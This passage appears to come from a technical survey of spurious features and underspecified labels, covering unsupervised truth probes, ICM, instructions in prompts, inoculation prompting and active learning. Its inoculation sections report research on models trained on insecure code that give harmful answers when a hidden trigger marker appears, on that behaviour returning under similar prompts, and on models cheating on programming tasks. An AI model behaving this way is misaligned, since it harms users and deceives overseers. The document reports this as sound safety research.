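$$[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0 + 0.$$

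A probe for animals can satisfy the objective as well as a probe for truth, because both can reach zero, the lowest possible loss. The unlabelled questions don't determine which of these features the probe should learn, just as the red squares and blue circles don't determine whether the intended concept is colour or shape.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can represent every such feature. Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so a linear probe can represent such a feature only if the activations also encode how it combines with the answer. Which available feature the probe learns depends on inductive bias, including the model, the prompt and the optimisation method.

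In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods on film reviews, using activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair called a review positive in one version and negative in the other. The researchers then added a character named Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly assigned her a positive or negative opinion of each review. All three methods identified the reviews' sentiment well without Alice, but predicted her opinion instead when she was included. A logistic regression trained on correct labels still identified the sentiment well, so the activations still encoded it.

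Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, which is a simpler explanation than that they found Alice's beliefs. Under either explanation, the probes learned a prominent feature other than the intended one.

In another experiment, Alice answered wrongly only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies and the rest gave the correct topic, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. This resembles ordinary training in near-ties, where the random seed decides the outcome.

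A stricter consistency rule would probably exclude arbitrary features, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would single out truth. Encoding the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people is useful to a language model, and those beliefs can be logically consistent too. Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many.

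### Professors, punctuation and political claims

Alice's opinion was an artificial distraction, and the 2023 experiments mostly tested unsupervised probes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Its salience experiments used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, with no written reasoning.

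The methods included asking the model directly, CCS, principal components and *bootstrapped prompting*, in which the model's own answers become the labelled examples in its next prompt. Canavan and colleagues also trained an easy-to-hard probe on labelled comparisons of numbers. For supervised ceilings, they put correctly labelled examples from the task itself in the prompt, or trained a linear probe on such examples.

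The first task used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge which was better. Canavan and colleagues then added one distracting feature at a time to a randomly chosen solution.

| Added feature | What changed | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A professor gives the same answer as one solution | Most methods lost over 10 points |
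| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | Past or future tense instead of present | Most stayed within 2 points |

A loss of 10 points is large here. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report a related test of the same model on single maths solutions. With correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the model reached only about 68% accuracy, 18 points above guessing.

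The professor agreed with the correct solution only half the time, so the data contained many cases where the two disagreed. But without correct labels, these cases don't count against the professor rule.

The second task used LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had a label for factual correctness and one for political stance, and the two were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched stance better than correctness, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles built from principal components still gave answers that matched stance better than correctness.

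Ignorance may explain some of the errors, since a model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether a politician's claim about a state budget is true. But the answers followed stance, and ignorance alone would produce answers unrelated to it.

The easy-to-hard probe failed in this way too, which is odd because it was trained on comparisons of numbers. These have no political leaning, so following politics could not have helped the probe fit its labels. One possible reason is that political leaning shifts the activations much more than correctness does, so even a probe that overlaps slightly with the political direction will mostly follow it.

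On a third task, which used comments from news sites, every method except bootstrapped prompting detected toxicity about as well as sexual content, or better, even when the prompt asked for sexual content.

### What ensembles and easy labels recovered

If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, the intended concept may still be the second or tenth most prominent. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components. One version took a majority vote of the probes and reversed any probe that disagreed with the current majority more than half the time. Another weighted each probe according to its AUROC on the labelled number comparisons, with a probe at 0.9 counting about 55 times as much as one at chance.

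Ensembles of principal components avoided the political feature on LIAR but didn't help with the news comments. A mixed method trained a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss and the loss on easy labels. Mixed methods and ensembles sometimes beat the other methods, but none did so reliably. *Cluster-Norm*, an earlier proposal that sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, made no appreciable difference to the professor problem.

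Training only on easy labels worked best on a different challenge, detecting malicious computer commands when almost all the unlabelled training examples were safe. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75. The imbalance couldn't harm this probe because it never used those unlabelled examples. With the smaller Llama, the probe reached only 0.67.

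Searching for consistent answers can also pick out a political view instead of truth. In a post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues describe a test that mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. An ideal method would have left the opinions uncertain, but bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct.

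### Matching supervised training without labels

These failures contrast with a striking success the year before. Wen and colleagues developed *internal coherence maximisation*, or ICM, which makes a pretrained model label a dataset and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, it seeks a high value of

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; \text{all other labelled examples}\big) - I(D).$$

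The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, which favours labels that follow a single concept the model recognises. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both marked correct. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time.

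The table compares ICM with supervised training. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama for GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter Llama for the other tasks. The Alpaca task is to judge which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | Training examples | Supervised | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,560 | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
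| Alpaca | 2,048 | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

ICM also reached 79.7% on the blog posts, close to the 80.5% from correct labels and far above the annotators' own accuracy.

Later work suggests that these tasks are fairly easy to solve without labels. Shrivastava and colleagues found that prompts with *random* labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. The examples presumably help the model recognise the task even when their labels are wrong. A simple method that combined bootstrapping with logical consistency recovered 83–100% of it.

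With about 30,000 labelled examples instead of 2,000, supervised fine-tuning improved by about 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly either didn't improve or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples.

According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency check behind the TruthfulQA result used the correct labels to decide which answers had to receive the same label. A model that could identify one obviously false answer could then label the others correctly, even if it could not classify any of them individually.

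### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun and generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The 70-billion-parameter Llama had to judge which poem was better, with no mention of the preference. ICM did no better than guessing.

This broadly fits the salience account. ICM looks for a concept that the model already connects with the task, and correctness is a natural way to sort maths solutions, whereas the sun has little to do with a poem's quality. But no unsupervised method could have passed this test reliably, because the unlabelled poems and the instruction fit a dislike of the sun as well as they fit a liking for it.

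The result also doesn't show that the model encodes the word "sun" weakly. Whether a text contains a particular word is usually easy to extract, and a few labelled pairs would probably be enough to teach the preference. When Wen and colleagues call the concept "not salient", they mean it's far from the model's concept of a good poem, not that it has a small activation difference or a long description length.

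The salience account also doesn't explain why ICM didn't find the sun rule. Labels that always favour the sun poem are logically consistent, and a model that has seen many of them should be able to predict the next one, so they might score highly on $U(D)$. Perhaps another set of labels scored higher, or perhaps the search never reached the sun rule from its random start. Comparing the score of the sun labels with the score of the labels ICM chose would help distinguish these two explanations.

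ICM's success on ordinary tasks doesn't solve the central problem either. Shared misconceptions can be consistent and easy to predict from one another, so a high score doesn't distinguish them from truth. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to reveal superhuman knowledge where salient human beliefs are wrong.

### Measuring salience before the test

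Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's agreement is more salient than punctuation or tense, and that political leaning is more salient than factual correctness. They infer this from the features the methods followed, and present it as a hypothesis. Salience can explain these results only if it is measured independently of them.

The mean activation difference is one candidate for predicting which features will cause trouble, since it predicted which of two text features a probe would learn. Lying ranked near the bottom by this measure. Before running any of the methods, researchers could measure how much agreement, punctuation, tense and correctness each change the difference within a contrast pair, and use the results to make predictions. This would need some correct labels, but only on benchmark tasks that already have them.

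Suppose correctness shifts the difference within each pair by $\pm t$ and the professor's agreement shifts it by $\pm a$, with $t$ and $a$ perpendicular and all four combinations of signs equally common. The variance along the two directions is then $\lVert t \rVert^2$ and $\lVert a \rVert^2$, so the first principal component lies entirely along the longer of $t$ and $a$. If nothing else varies much, its accuracy should fall abruptly to chance once $a$ becomes longer than $t$. A gradual decline would suggest that $t$ and $a$ are not perpendicular or that their lengths vary between problems.

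Researchers could vary the strength of the distraction to find that point. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar with an instruction-tuned version of T5, which clearly followed Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times. If salience is the cause, the switch should happen when the activation difference for her opinion becomes larger than the one for the correct answer.

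The professor experiment needs one more control, because a professor's answer is normally evidence about the truth. When a model's arithmetic is uncertain, its output might reasonably shift toward that answer, even if agreement with the professor isn't especially prominent in its activations. Replacing the professor with someone the prompt describes as guessing at random would keep the agreement in the text but remove the reason to trust the answer. If accuracy still fell by 10 points, salience would be the better explanation.

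## Can a description of the task settle what the labels leave open?

Someone who wants a model to sort red squares and blue circles by shape can say "shape" in the task description. That word eliminates the colour rule and both combined rules, which no number of extra red squares could do, because colour and shape are fully confounded in the labelled examples.

Language models can use such a description because they can take their task from text. In *in-context learning*, the prompt contains the labelled examples followed by a new input, and the model continues the text with a label. No weights change. With an instruction $s$ at the start of the prompt, the model's answer for an input $x$ is

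$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid s,\; x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n,\; x).$$

In ordinary training, the intended concept affects the loss only through the labels. Here it can also affect the answer through $s$. But the model may not follow the instruction, especially if it is strongly biased toward another feature.

### Sixteen ambiguous reviews

Si, Friedman and colleagues tested this on two versions of GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). The first, davinci, had only been trained to predict text, while text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label perfectly. For instance, every review labelled 1 might be positive and end in an exclamation mark, while every review labelled 0 might be negative and end in a full stop. The researchers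 tested the models on 1,200 conflict cases, using three random sets of examples.

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to most other features of a review. When sentiment competed with the final punctuation mark, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment in 99.1% of the conflict cases and davinci in 98.3%. The models differed on sentence pairs from MultiNLI. When the labels fitted both word overlap and whether the second sentence follows from the first, davinci followed overlap 69.5% of the time and text-davinci-002 39.2%. Neither model had a clear overall preference on toxic comments.

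Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the other feature, in four ways:

- an instruction that named the feature
- label words that described it, such as "short" and "long" instead of 1 and 0
- a sentence after each example explaining the label by that feature
- counterexamples in place of half of the 16 examples

The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature when sentiment was the competitor.

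| Intended feature | No help | Instruction | Label words | Explanations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | about 15% | 3.4% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

An instruction was enough to make the model sort reviews by source, but it mostly failed to make the model sort them by punctuation. Even the 49.5% score with explanations is weak evidence that the model used punctuation, because a model that gave every review the same label would score 50%.

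The most surprising result is in the counterexample column, where the model still followed sentiment on 98% of the conflict cases. Eight of the 16 examples there are counterexamples, so sentiment matches the label only half the time, while punctuation always matches it. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning works partly by recognising a familiar task rather than learning one from the examples. Sorting reviews by sentiment is a much more common task than sorting them by punctuation. The model may also have been bad at noticing punctuation. Testing it on reviews that all have the same sentiment would help to separate these explanations.

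Instructions helped only text-davinci-002, the model trained to follow them. Averaged over all the tasks, they made it follow the less standard feature 24 percentage points more often, but made davinci do so 2.4 points less often. Label words and counterexamples worked better for davinci.

### Newer models

These experiments date from January 2023, and models have become much better at following instructions since then. *When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder version of the problem, where the description and the examples contradict each other. A prompt might describe one mathematical function in words and give ten input–output examples of another. The model then had to compute the output for an input on which the two functions differ.

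Of the answers that matched either function, 77.8% followed the description. The figure rose to 93.0% when the description used formal notation instead of plain language. Llama-3.3-70B followed the examples over a plain-language description only 3% of the time, but GPT-5-nano did so 50% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 56%. Within each model family, more capable versions tended to follow the examples more often, perhaps because they were better at working out the function from the examples.

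It's hard to say what these percentages imply for ambiguous labels. An instruction that agrees with every example should be easier to follow than one that contradicts them. But inferring a function from ten examples is difficult, which gives the description an advantage it wouldn't have against an obvious feature such as sentiment.

Without a description of the task, ambiguous examples still reduce the accuracy of recent models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, example pairs such as a country and a sport, without naming the relation, and had them complete a new pair. The models were more accurate when the examples identified the relation than when they were ambiguous, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

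### Naming the feature for a classifier

The 2026 study that ranked 37 text features also tested whether an instruction can get the model to use the weaker of two competing features. The prompt replaced a neutral question with the name of one of the features, a description of both its values, and an instruction to ignore everything else about the passage. Each of the 663 pairs has two features to name, which gives 1,326 cases.

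In the large majority of cases, naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it. This was also true most of the time when the classifier had favored a competing feature, which is the case that matters in practice, though such a shift isn't always enough to change which feature it favors. The classifier moved away from some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when they were named, which the author attributes to their having little room to gain. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well even for lying and the other safety-related features.

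A likely reason is that the instruction lets the model answer many training examples correctly from the start. Those examples then change the model little, so it has little reason to learn the spurious feature. This would also explain why naming lying in the instruction worked better with the larger model, which can presumably follow it better before training.

The linear probe's results on averaged activations barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and the model could have used it while processing every word. The author concludes that naming a feature changes the model's answer without changing how it represents the passage.

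An instruction can have little effect on which feature a probe follows. If it adds the same vector to the average activation of every passage, that vector cancels out of the difference between the two classes, so the probe still follows the feature with the longer shift. To change this, the instruction would have to lengthen the named feature's shift relative to the other one.

An independent experiment supports the author's interpretation. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured how well a linear classifier could separate sentences by emotion using a language model's activations. An instruction to classify emotions barely changed the activations averaged over the sentence, but it made the categories much easier to separate at the last token, where the model forms its answer. If the same holds for the 37 features, naming a feature should affect a probe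 on the last token more than a probe on the whole passage.

Unlike instructions, labelled examples in the prompt changed the sentence activations. But the effect was nearly the same when Kirsanov and colleagues replaced the category names with letters or shuffled them, so it came mainly from having similar sentences in the prompt, not from the labels.

### Naming the feature you don't want

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer instead adds an instruction to the training prompts that names the *unwanted* feature or behaviour, then removes the instruction when using the model. Two groups developed the method at about the same time.

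Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on new prompts that left the sentence out, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompts named capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish with normal capitalisation. The two habits always appeared together in the training answers, so only the added sentence could have separated them.

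Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) also tested a spurious correlation in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training set, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0 to 2. The test set reversed this correlation. To inoculate the model, they added sentences such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the training prompts. Over at least ten runs, the best of six such sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Similar sentences about food or shoe size worked much worse.

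The ambiance labels were less ambiguous than the Spanish answers. Ambiance separates high ratings from low ones but not a 3 from a 4, so using sentiment could still help the model fit the labels.

It may seem odd that naming a feature during training strengthens it in one experiment and suppresses it in another. The difference is whether the instruction stays in the prompt. A model from Wichers and colleagues makes this clearer. Let $T^*$ be how strongly the training answers show a trait, and $T_s$ how strongly the untrained model already shows it when given the instruction $s$. Training then has to make up only the difference, and a fraction $k$ of that change carries over to prompts without the instruction:

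$$\text{change without the instruction} = k\,(T^* - T_s).$$

Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for some trait, and the untrained model scores 10 without any instruction. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the score by 80. If an instruction alone raises it to 85, fine-tuning adds only 5. With $k = 1$, the model then scores 10 + 5 = 15 without the instruction. By the same reasoning, someone who names the *intended* concept during training should keep the instruction afterwards, or the model may show less of that concept than if they had never named it.

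The formula predicts that the more an instruction produces the unwanted trait before training, the better it will suppress that trait afterwards. The correlation between the two effects was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. The formula also predicts side effects when two traits are related. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, using an instruction to be playful as the inoculation. This suppressed the playfulness but also much of the empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

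### The unwanted feature can come back

Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted feature from the model. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated review model that ambiance means higher ratings, it relied on ambiance again. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every programming task when the prompt included the inoculation instruction, and on almost none when it didn't.

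In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models inoculated against the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow from training on insecure code or other bad examples. The models looked fine on standard tests, but prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction brought the behaviour back, even when they had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on answers with written reasoning, generally reduced the problem without eliminating it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to bring a behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similar wording did, though the evidence is only correlational and covers just two behaviours.

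A classifier may therefore stop using a spurious feature on ordinary inputs but use it again on inputs that resemble the training prompts. A test set without such prompts wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What someone has to know in advance

A labeller can name the intended concept if they know what they want and can put it into words. For the description to help, the model must understand those words in the same way, which is hard to guarantee for a concept like truth. Several methods in the previous section tracked political stance even when the prompt specified factual correctness.

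Inoculation requires knowing what might go wrong, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. But a rough description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special marker in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then gave harmful answers when the marker appeared. An inoculation instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token", without identifying the marker, largely prevented this. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

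The untrained model must usually also be able to show the unwanted behaviour on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions to behave harmfully, such as by giving bad medical advice, often failed to produce the behaviour, perhaps because the model refused. Small changes in wording can also matter. When Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model would agree with users' wrong answers, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

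It also helps to know which examples show the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared adding the instruction to every training example with adding it only to the examples that show that trait. On average over six tasks, the selective version suppressed the unwanted trait better and preserved more of the wanted one. But in a fully confounded set like the Spanish answers in capitals, every example shows both traits, so the selective version would also add the instruction to every example.

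Even with a good description, accuracy on fully confounded data can't show whether the model followed it. Checking that requires at least a few examples where the intended concept and the spurious feature predict different labels.

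## Which further labels settle the matter, and how can they be found?

Only conflict cases can separate two confounded concepts, so when someone labels more examples, it matters more which ones they choose than how many.

In the example of red squares and blue circles, labelling one blue square and one red circle is enough to pick one rule out of four, but labelling more red squares doesn't eliminate any rules. In general, $m$ yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most $2^m$ rules.

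### What random labelling costs

If a share $q$ of the available examples are conflict cases, $n$ randomly chosen examples include none of them with probability $(1-q)^n$.

| Share of conflict cases | Chance that 20 random labels include none | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

One conflict case may not be enough, because the two kinds of conflict case eliminate different rules. In the Waterbirds training set, 3.8% of the images are landbirds on water and 1.2% are waterbirds on land, so getting at least one of each takes about 92 random draws on average.

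The same scaling appears in work on systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) estimates that the number of random labels needed grows with the size of the pool divided by the number of examples on which the candidate rules disagree. The paper's greedy alternative lists the rules that still fit and labels the example that could eliminate the most of them. This usually takes far fewer labels, though the paper gives no worst-case guarantee.

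A labeller who knows that the background is the spurious feature can search for conflict cases, such as waterbirds on land. Finding these cases is harder when the spurious feature is unknown.

### How many counterexamples are enough?

The 2026 study that ranked 37 text features by strength also tested the effect of adding counterexamples, labelled by the weaker of two features, to a training set in which the two were fully confounded. In both fine-tuning and probing, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not on their share of the training set. If that holds generally, 20 counterexamples should do about as much among 2,000 ordinary passages as among 200.

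This agrees with the earlier max-margin and compression examples, where the number of counterexamples also mattered much more than the total number of labels.

In another experiment, the researchers trained on three cells of the two-by-two grid and tested on the fourth. For example, if the intended concept is code and the spurious feature is Spanish, the training set might contain Spanish code, English prose and English code, leaving Spanish prose for the test. Across all 663 pairs of features, adding the third cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

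The classifier got the fourth cell right in 69% of pairs. It failed systematically when the spurious feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended one (odds of about 330,000 to 1). Most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying, which are weak features. When the spurious feature changed the whole text, as leetspeak does, the third cell made almost no difference.

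Three cells leave some ambiguity, because "code or Spanish" fits all of those labels too. Whether a classifier ends up with such a rule depends on how it is regularised. Take the earlier model in which the spurious feature has size $a$ and the intended concept has size $b$, with equal numbers of examples in the three cells. A max-margin classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature and gets the fourth cell right. But a classifier that scores inputs along the line between the class averages gives the fourth cell a score proportional to

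$$\tfrac{3}{2}a^2 - 2b^2,$$

where a positive score means that it follows the spurious feature. It gets the fourth cell wrong whenever $a$ is more than about 1.15 times $b$, so the third cell has barely helped. Adding equal numbers of examples from the fourth cell removes the problem, since the class averages then differ only in the intended concept.

### Labelling the most uncertain examples

*Uncertainty sampling* uses the model itself to look for informative examples. Tamkin and colleagues used it as follows on Waterbirds.

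1. Fine-tune a pretrained image network on a seed set of 40 labelled images.
2. Run the network on the remaining training images without looking at their labels. For each image $x$, record the probability of the network's preferred answer, $\max_y p(y \mid x)$.
3. Label the five images for which this probability is lowest.
4. Add them to the labelled set and fine-tune the original pretrained network again on the whole set.
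5. Repeat until 320 images have been added.

The labels were too few to set some aside for validation, so fine-tuning stopped when the training loss fell to 0.1% of its starting value. This worked about as well as using validation data to choose the stopping point.

The table compares this with labelling randomly chosen images or reviews. In the Treeperson dataset, photographs of people usually include buildings, and photographs without people usually contain trees. The other two datasets test a change of camera location and a change of reviewer, and have no single planted spurious feature.

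| Dataset | Seed labels | Labels added | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40 | 320, in fives | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| Treeperson | 40 | 320, in fives | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| iWildCam (animal photographs) | 182 | 1,456, in twenties | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 10 | 90, in twos | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

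On Waterbirds, the network selected images with mismatched birds and backgrounds far more often than chance would, and accuracy on those images rose by 25 points. The gain was already large with fewer labels. In a smaller test with 32 seed images and 64 more chosen one at a time, uncertainty sampling reached 85.6% average accuracy, compared with 69.9% for random sampling.

However, the starting labels in most runs were probably not fully confounded. A random seed set of 40 Waterbirds images contains two conflict cases on average, and only 13% of such sets contain none.

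Uncertainty sampling gave no benefit, or made things worse, when the networks had no pretraining. Even with pretraining, it did no better than random sampling on tumour images and satellite photographs, perhaps because these look so different from the pretraining images.

### When conflict cases look certain

A model that has learned the spurious rule may be confident about exactly the examples it gets wrong. For example, it may assign a high probability to "landbird" when the picture shows a waterbird in a forest, so uncertainty sampling doesn't select that picture for labeling.

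The two-feature model helps explain why this didn't happen in the Waterbirds experiment. The size of the score is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$ for an ordinary example and to $|a^2 - b^2|$ for a conflict case, which is always smaller. Suppose training has given ordinary examples a score of 5 nats, or 99.3% confidence. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, conflict cases score 4 nats, or 98.2%. The model is wrong about the conflict cases and still very confident, but slightly less confident than on ordinary examples. Uncertainty sampling ranks examples by confidence, so even this small difference is enough for it to select the conflict cases first.

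If $b$ is 0.3 instead of 1, conflict cases score 4.9 nats. Real images vary in many other ways, such as blur or an unusual pose, and this variation can easily hide a difference of 0.1 nats. If the representation doesn't encode the intended concept at all, there is no difference to find. Uncertainty sampling therefore works best when the model already encodes the intended concept fairly strongly, which pretraining provides. The network without pretraining selected too many images with water backgrounds, whichever bird they showed.

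Tamkin and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but their direct evidence for it is modest. They trained linear probes to distinguish the four combinations of bird and background. Before fine-tuning, the probes averaged 40% accuracy on the pretrained network and 31% on the other network, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier last-layer results on ImageNet features are better evidence that pretraining makes the birds decodable.

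Pretraining doesn't guarantee that uncertainty sampling will work, though. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2024), in *ALVIN*, fine-tuned BERT on six text datasets, starting with 0.1% of the examples labeled and adding 50 labeled examples at a time. They argue that uncertainty sampling overlooks conflict cases, such as a sentence pair that contains a negation word but is actually an entailment, because the model classifies it as a contradiction with high confidence. When 10% of the examples had labels, uncertainty sampling averaged 64.9% accuracy on data from other sources, compared with 64.7% for random sampling.

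Their own method averaged 69.4%. It finds labelled examples that were hard for the model to learn, takes points between their representations and those of easier examples from the same class, and selects unlabelled examples near those points. It therefore needs some unusual examples to be labelled already. The test data also came from different datasets, such as film reviews from another website, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to finding conflict cases.

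### Choosing a source instead of an example

If the model is only slightly less certain about conflict cases than about ordinary ones, averaging can make the difference visible. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) group unlabelled examples by source, such as the camera or region they came from. They average the model's uncertainty over each group, then label examples from the group with the highest average. With $n$ examples in a group, averaging shrinks the random variation by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ but leaves a systematic difference unchanged.

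The test used 4,000 coloured digits. Of these, 10% were conflict cases, all from one of four sources. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach a given worst-group accuracy.

| Method | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 427 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | 360 | not reached |
| Most uncertain individual images | 350 | 736 | not reached |
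| Random | not reached | not reached | not reached |

Putting every conflict case in one source makes the problem easier than usual. The method's advantage shrank when the sources were mixed, although it still did better with 12 sources and up to 10% mixing. On real tissue images from five hospitals, it needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy on the worst hospital, while equal sampling needed 464.

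Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues claim that ordinary uncertainty sampling fails when there are spurious correlations. The individual-image row also qualifies that claim, because uncertainty sampling was slow there but still did much better than random sampling.

### When found counterexamples don't help much

Finding conflict cases helps only if training on them changes the rule the model learns. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 more in batches of 100. Selecting the examples the model was least confident about produced batches with 36% conflict cases on average, against 4% for random selection. But on Waterbirds this raised final accuracy on conflict cases only from 43.8% to 49.6%, and on CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, it made almost no difference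 (40.3% against 40.1%).

Their two reasons are that 4,500 older examples dilute the new ones in the average loss, and that a large network can memorise the new ones as exceptions. The dilution argument conflicts with the finding that only the number of counterexamples matters. The two could both hold if ordinary examples dominate early in training but have little influence once the network fits them well. Dilution would then matter mainly if training stops early. Chew and Wang varied weight decay, the share of conflict cases in each batch and the number of rounds, but these tests don't separate dilution from memorisation.

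Their remedy keeps the new batch $Q$ apart from the older labels $O$. In the first round, they minimise

$$L_O(\theta) + L_Q\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_O(\theta)\big).$$

The second term measures the loss on the new batch after one training step on the old labels. It favours weights for which learning from the old labels also improves predictions on the new ones. Memorising the new labels separately would not achieve this. Later rounds build on the earlier ones in the same way. Accuracy on conflict cases rose to 65.5% on Waterbirds and 58.0% on CivilComments. Part of this improvement seems to have another cause, because the method also added 14 points on Waterbirds with random new examples, few of which were conflict cases.

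### Training two rules and choosing between them

All these methods start with one trained model and look for examples that might correct it. An alternative is to learn several rules that fit the labels, then find out which one the labeller meant. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a method called DivDis.

1. Give one network several output layers, called *heads*. Two are usually enough.
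2. Train every head to fit the labelled examples, while making the heads' answers on a separate set of unlabelled examples as independent of each other as possible.
3. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and label a few of them.
4. Keep the head that gets most of these right.

For heads $f_1, \dots, f_N$, training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

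$L$ is the ordinary loss on the labelled examples. $I$ is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled examples. It measures how much knowing one answer helps predict the other, and is zero when they are independent. The last term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that a head can't become independent by giving every unlabelled image the same label.

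The method aims for independence rather than just disagreement because a head could disagree with a background classifier on every unlabelled image while still using the background, by always giving the opposite answer.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on fully confounded versions of standard datasets, marked "CC" for complete correlation. They used 16 labels to choose between two heads, and the table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy.

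| Dataset | Intended concept | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird type | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
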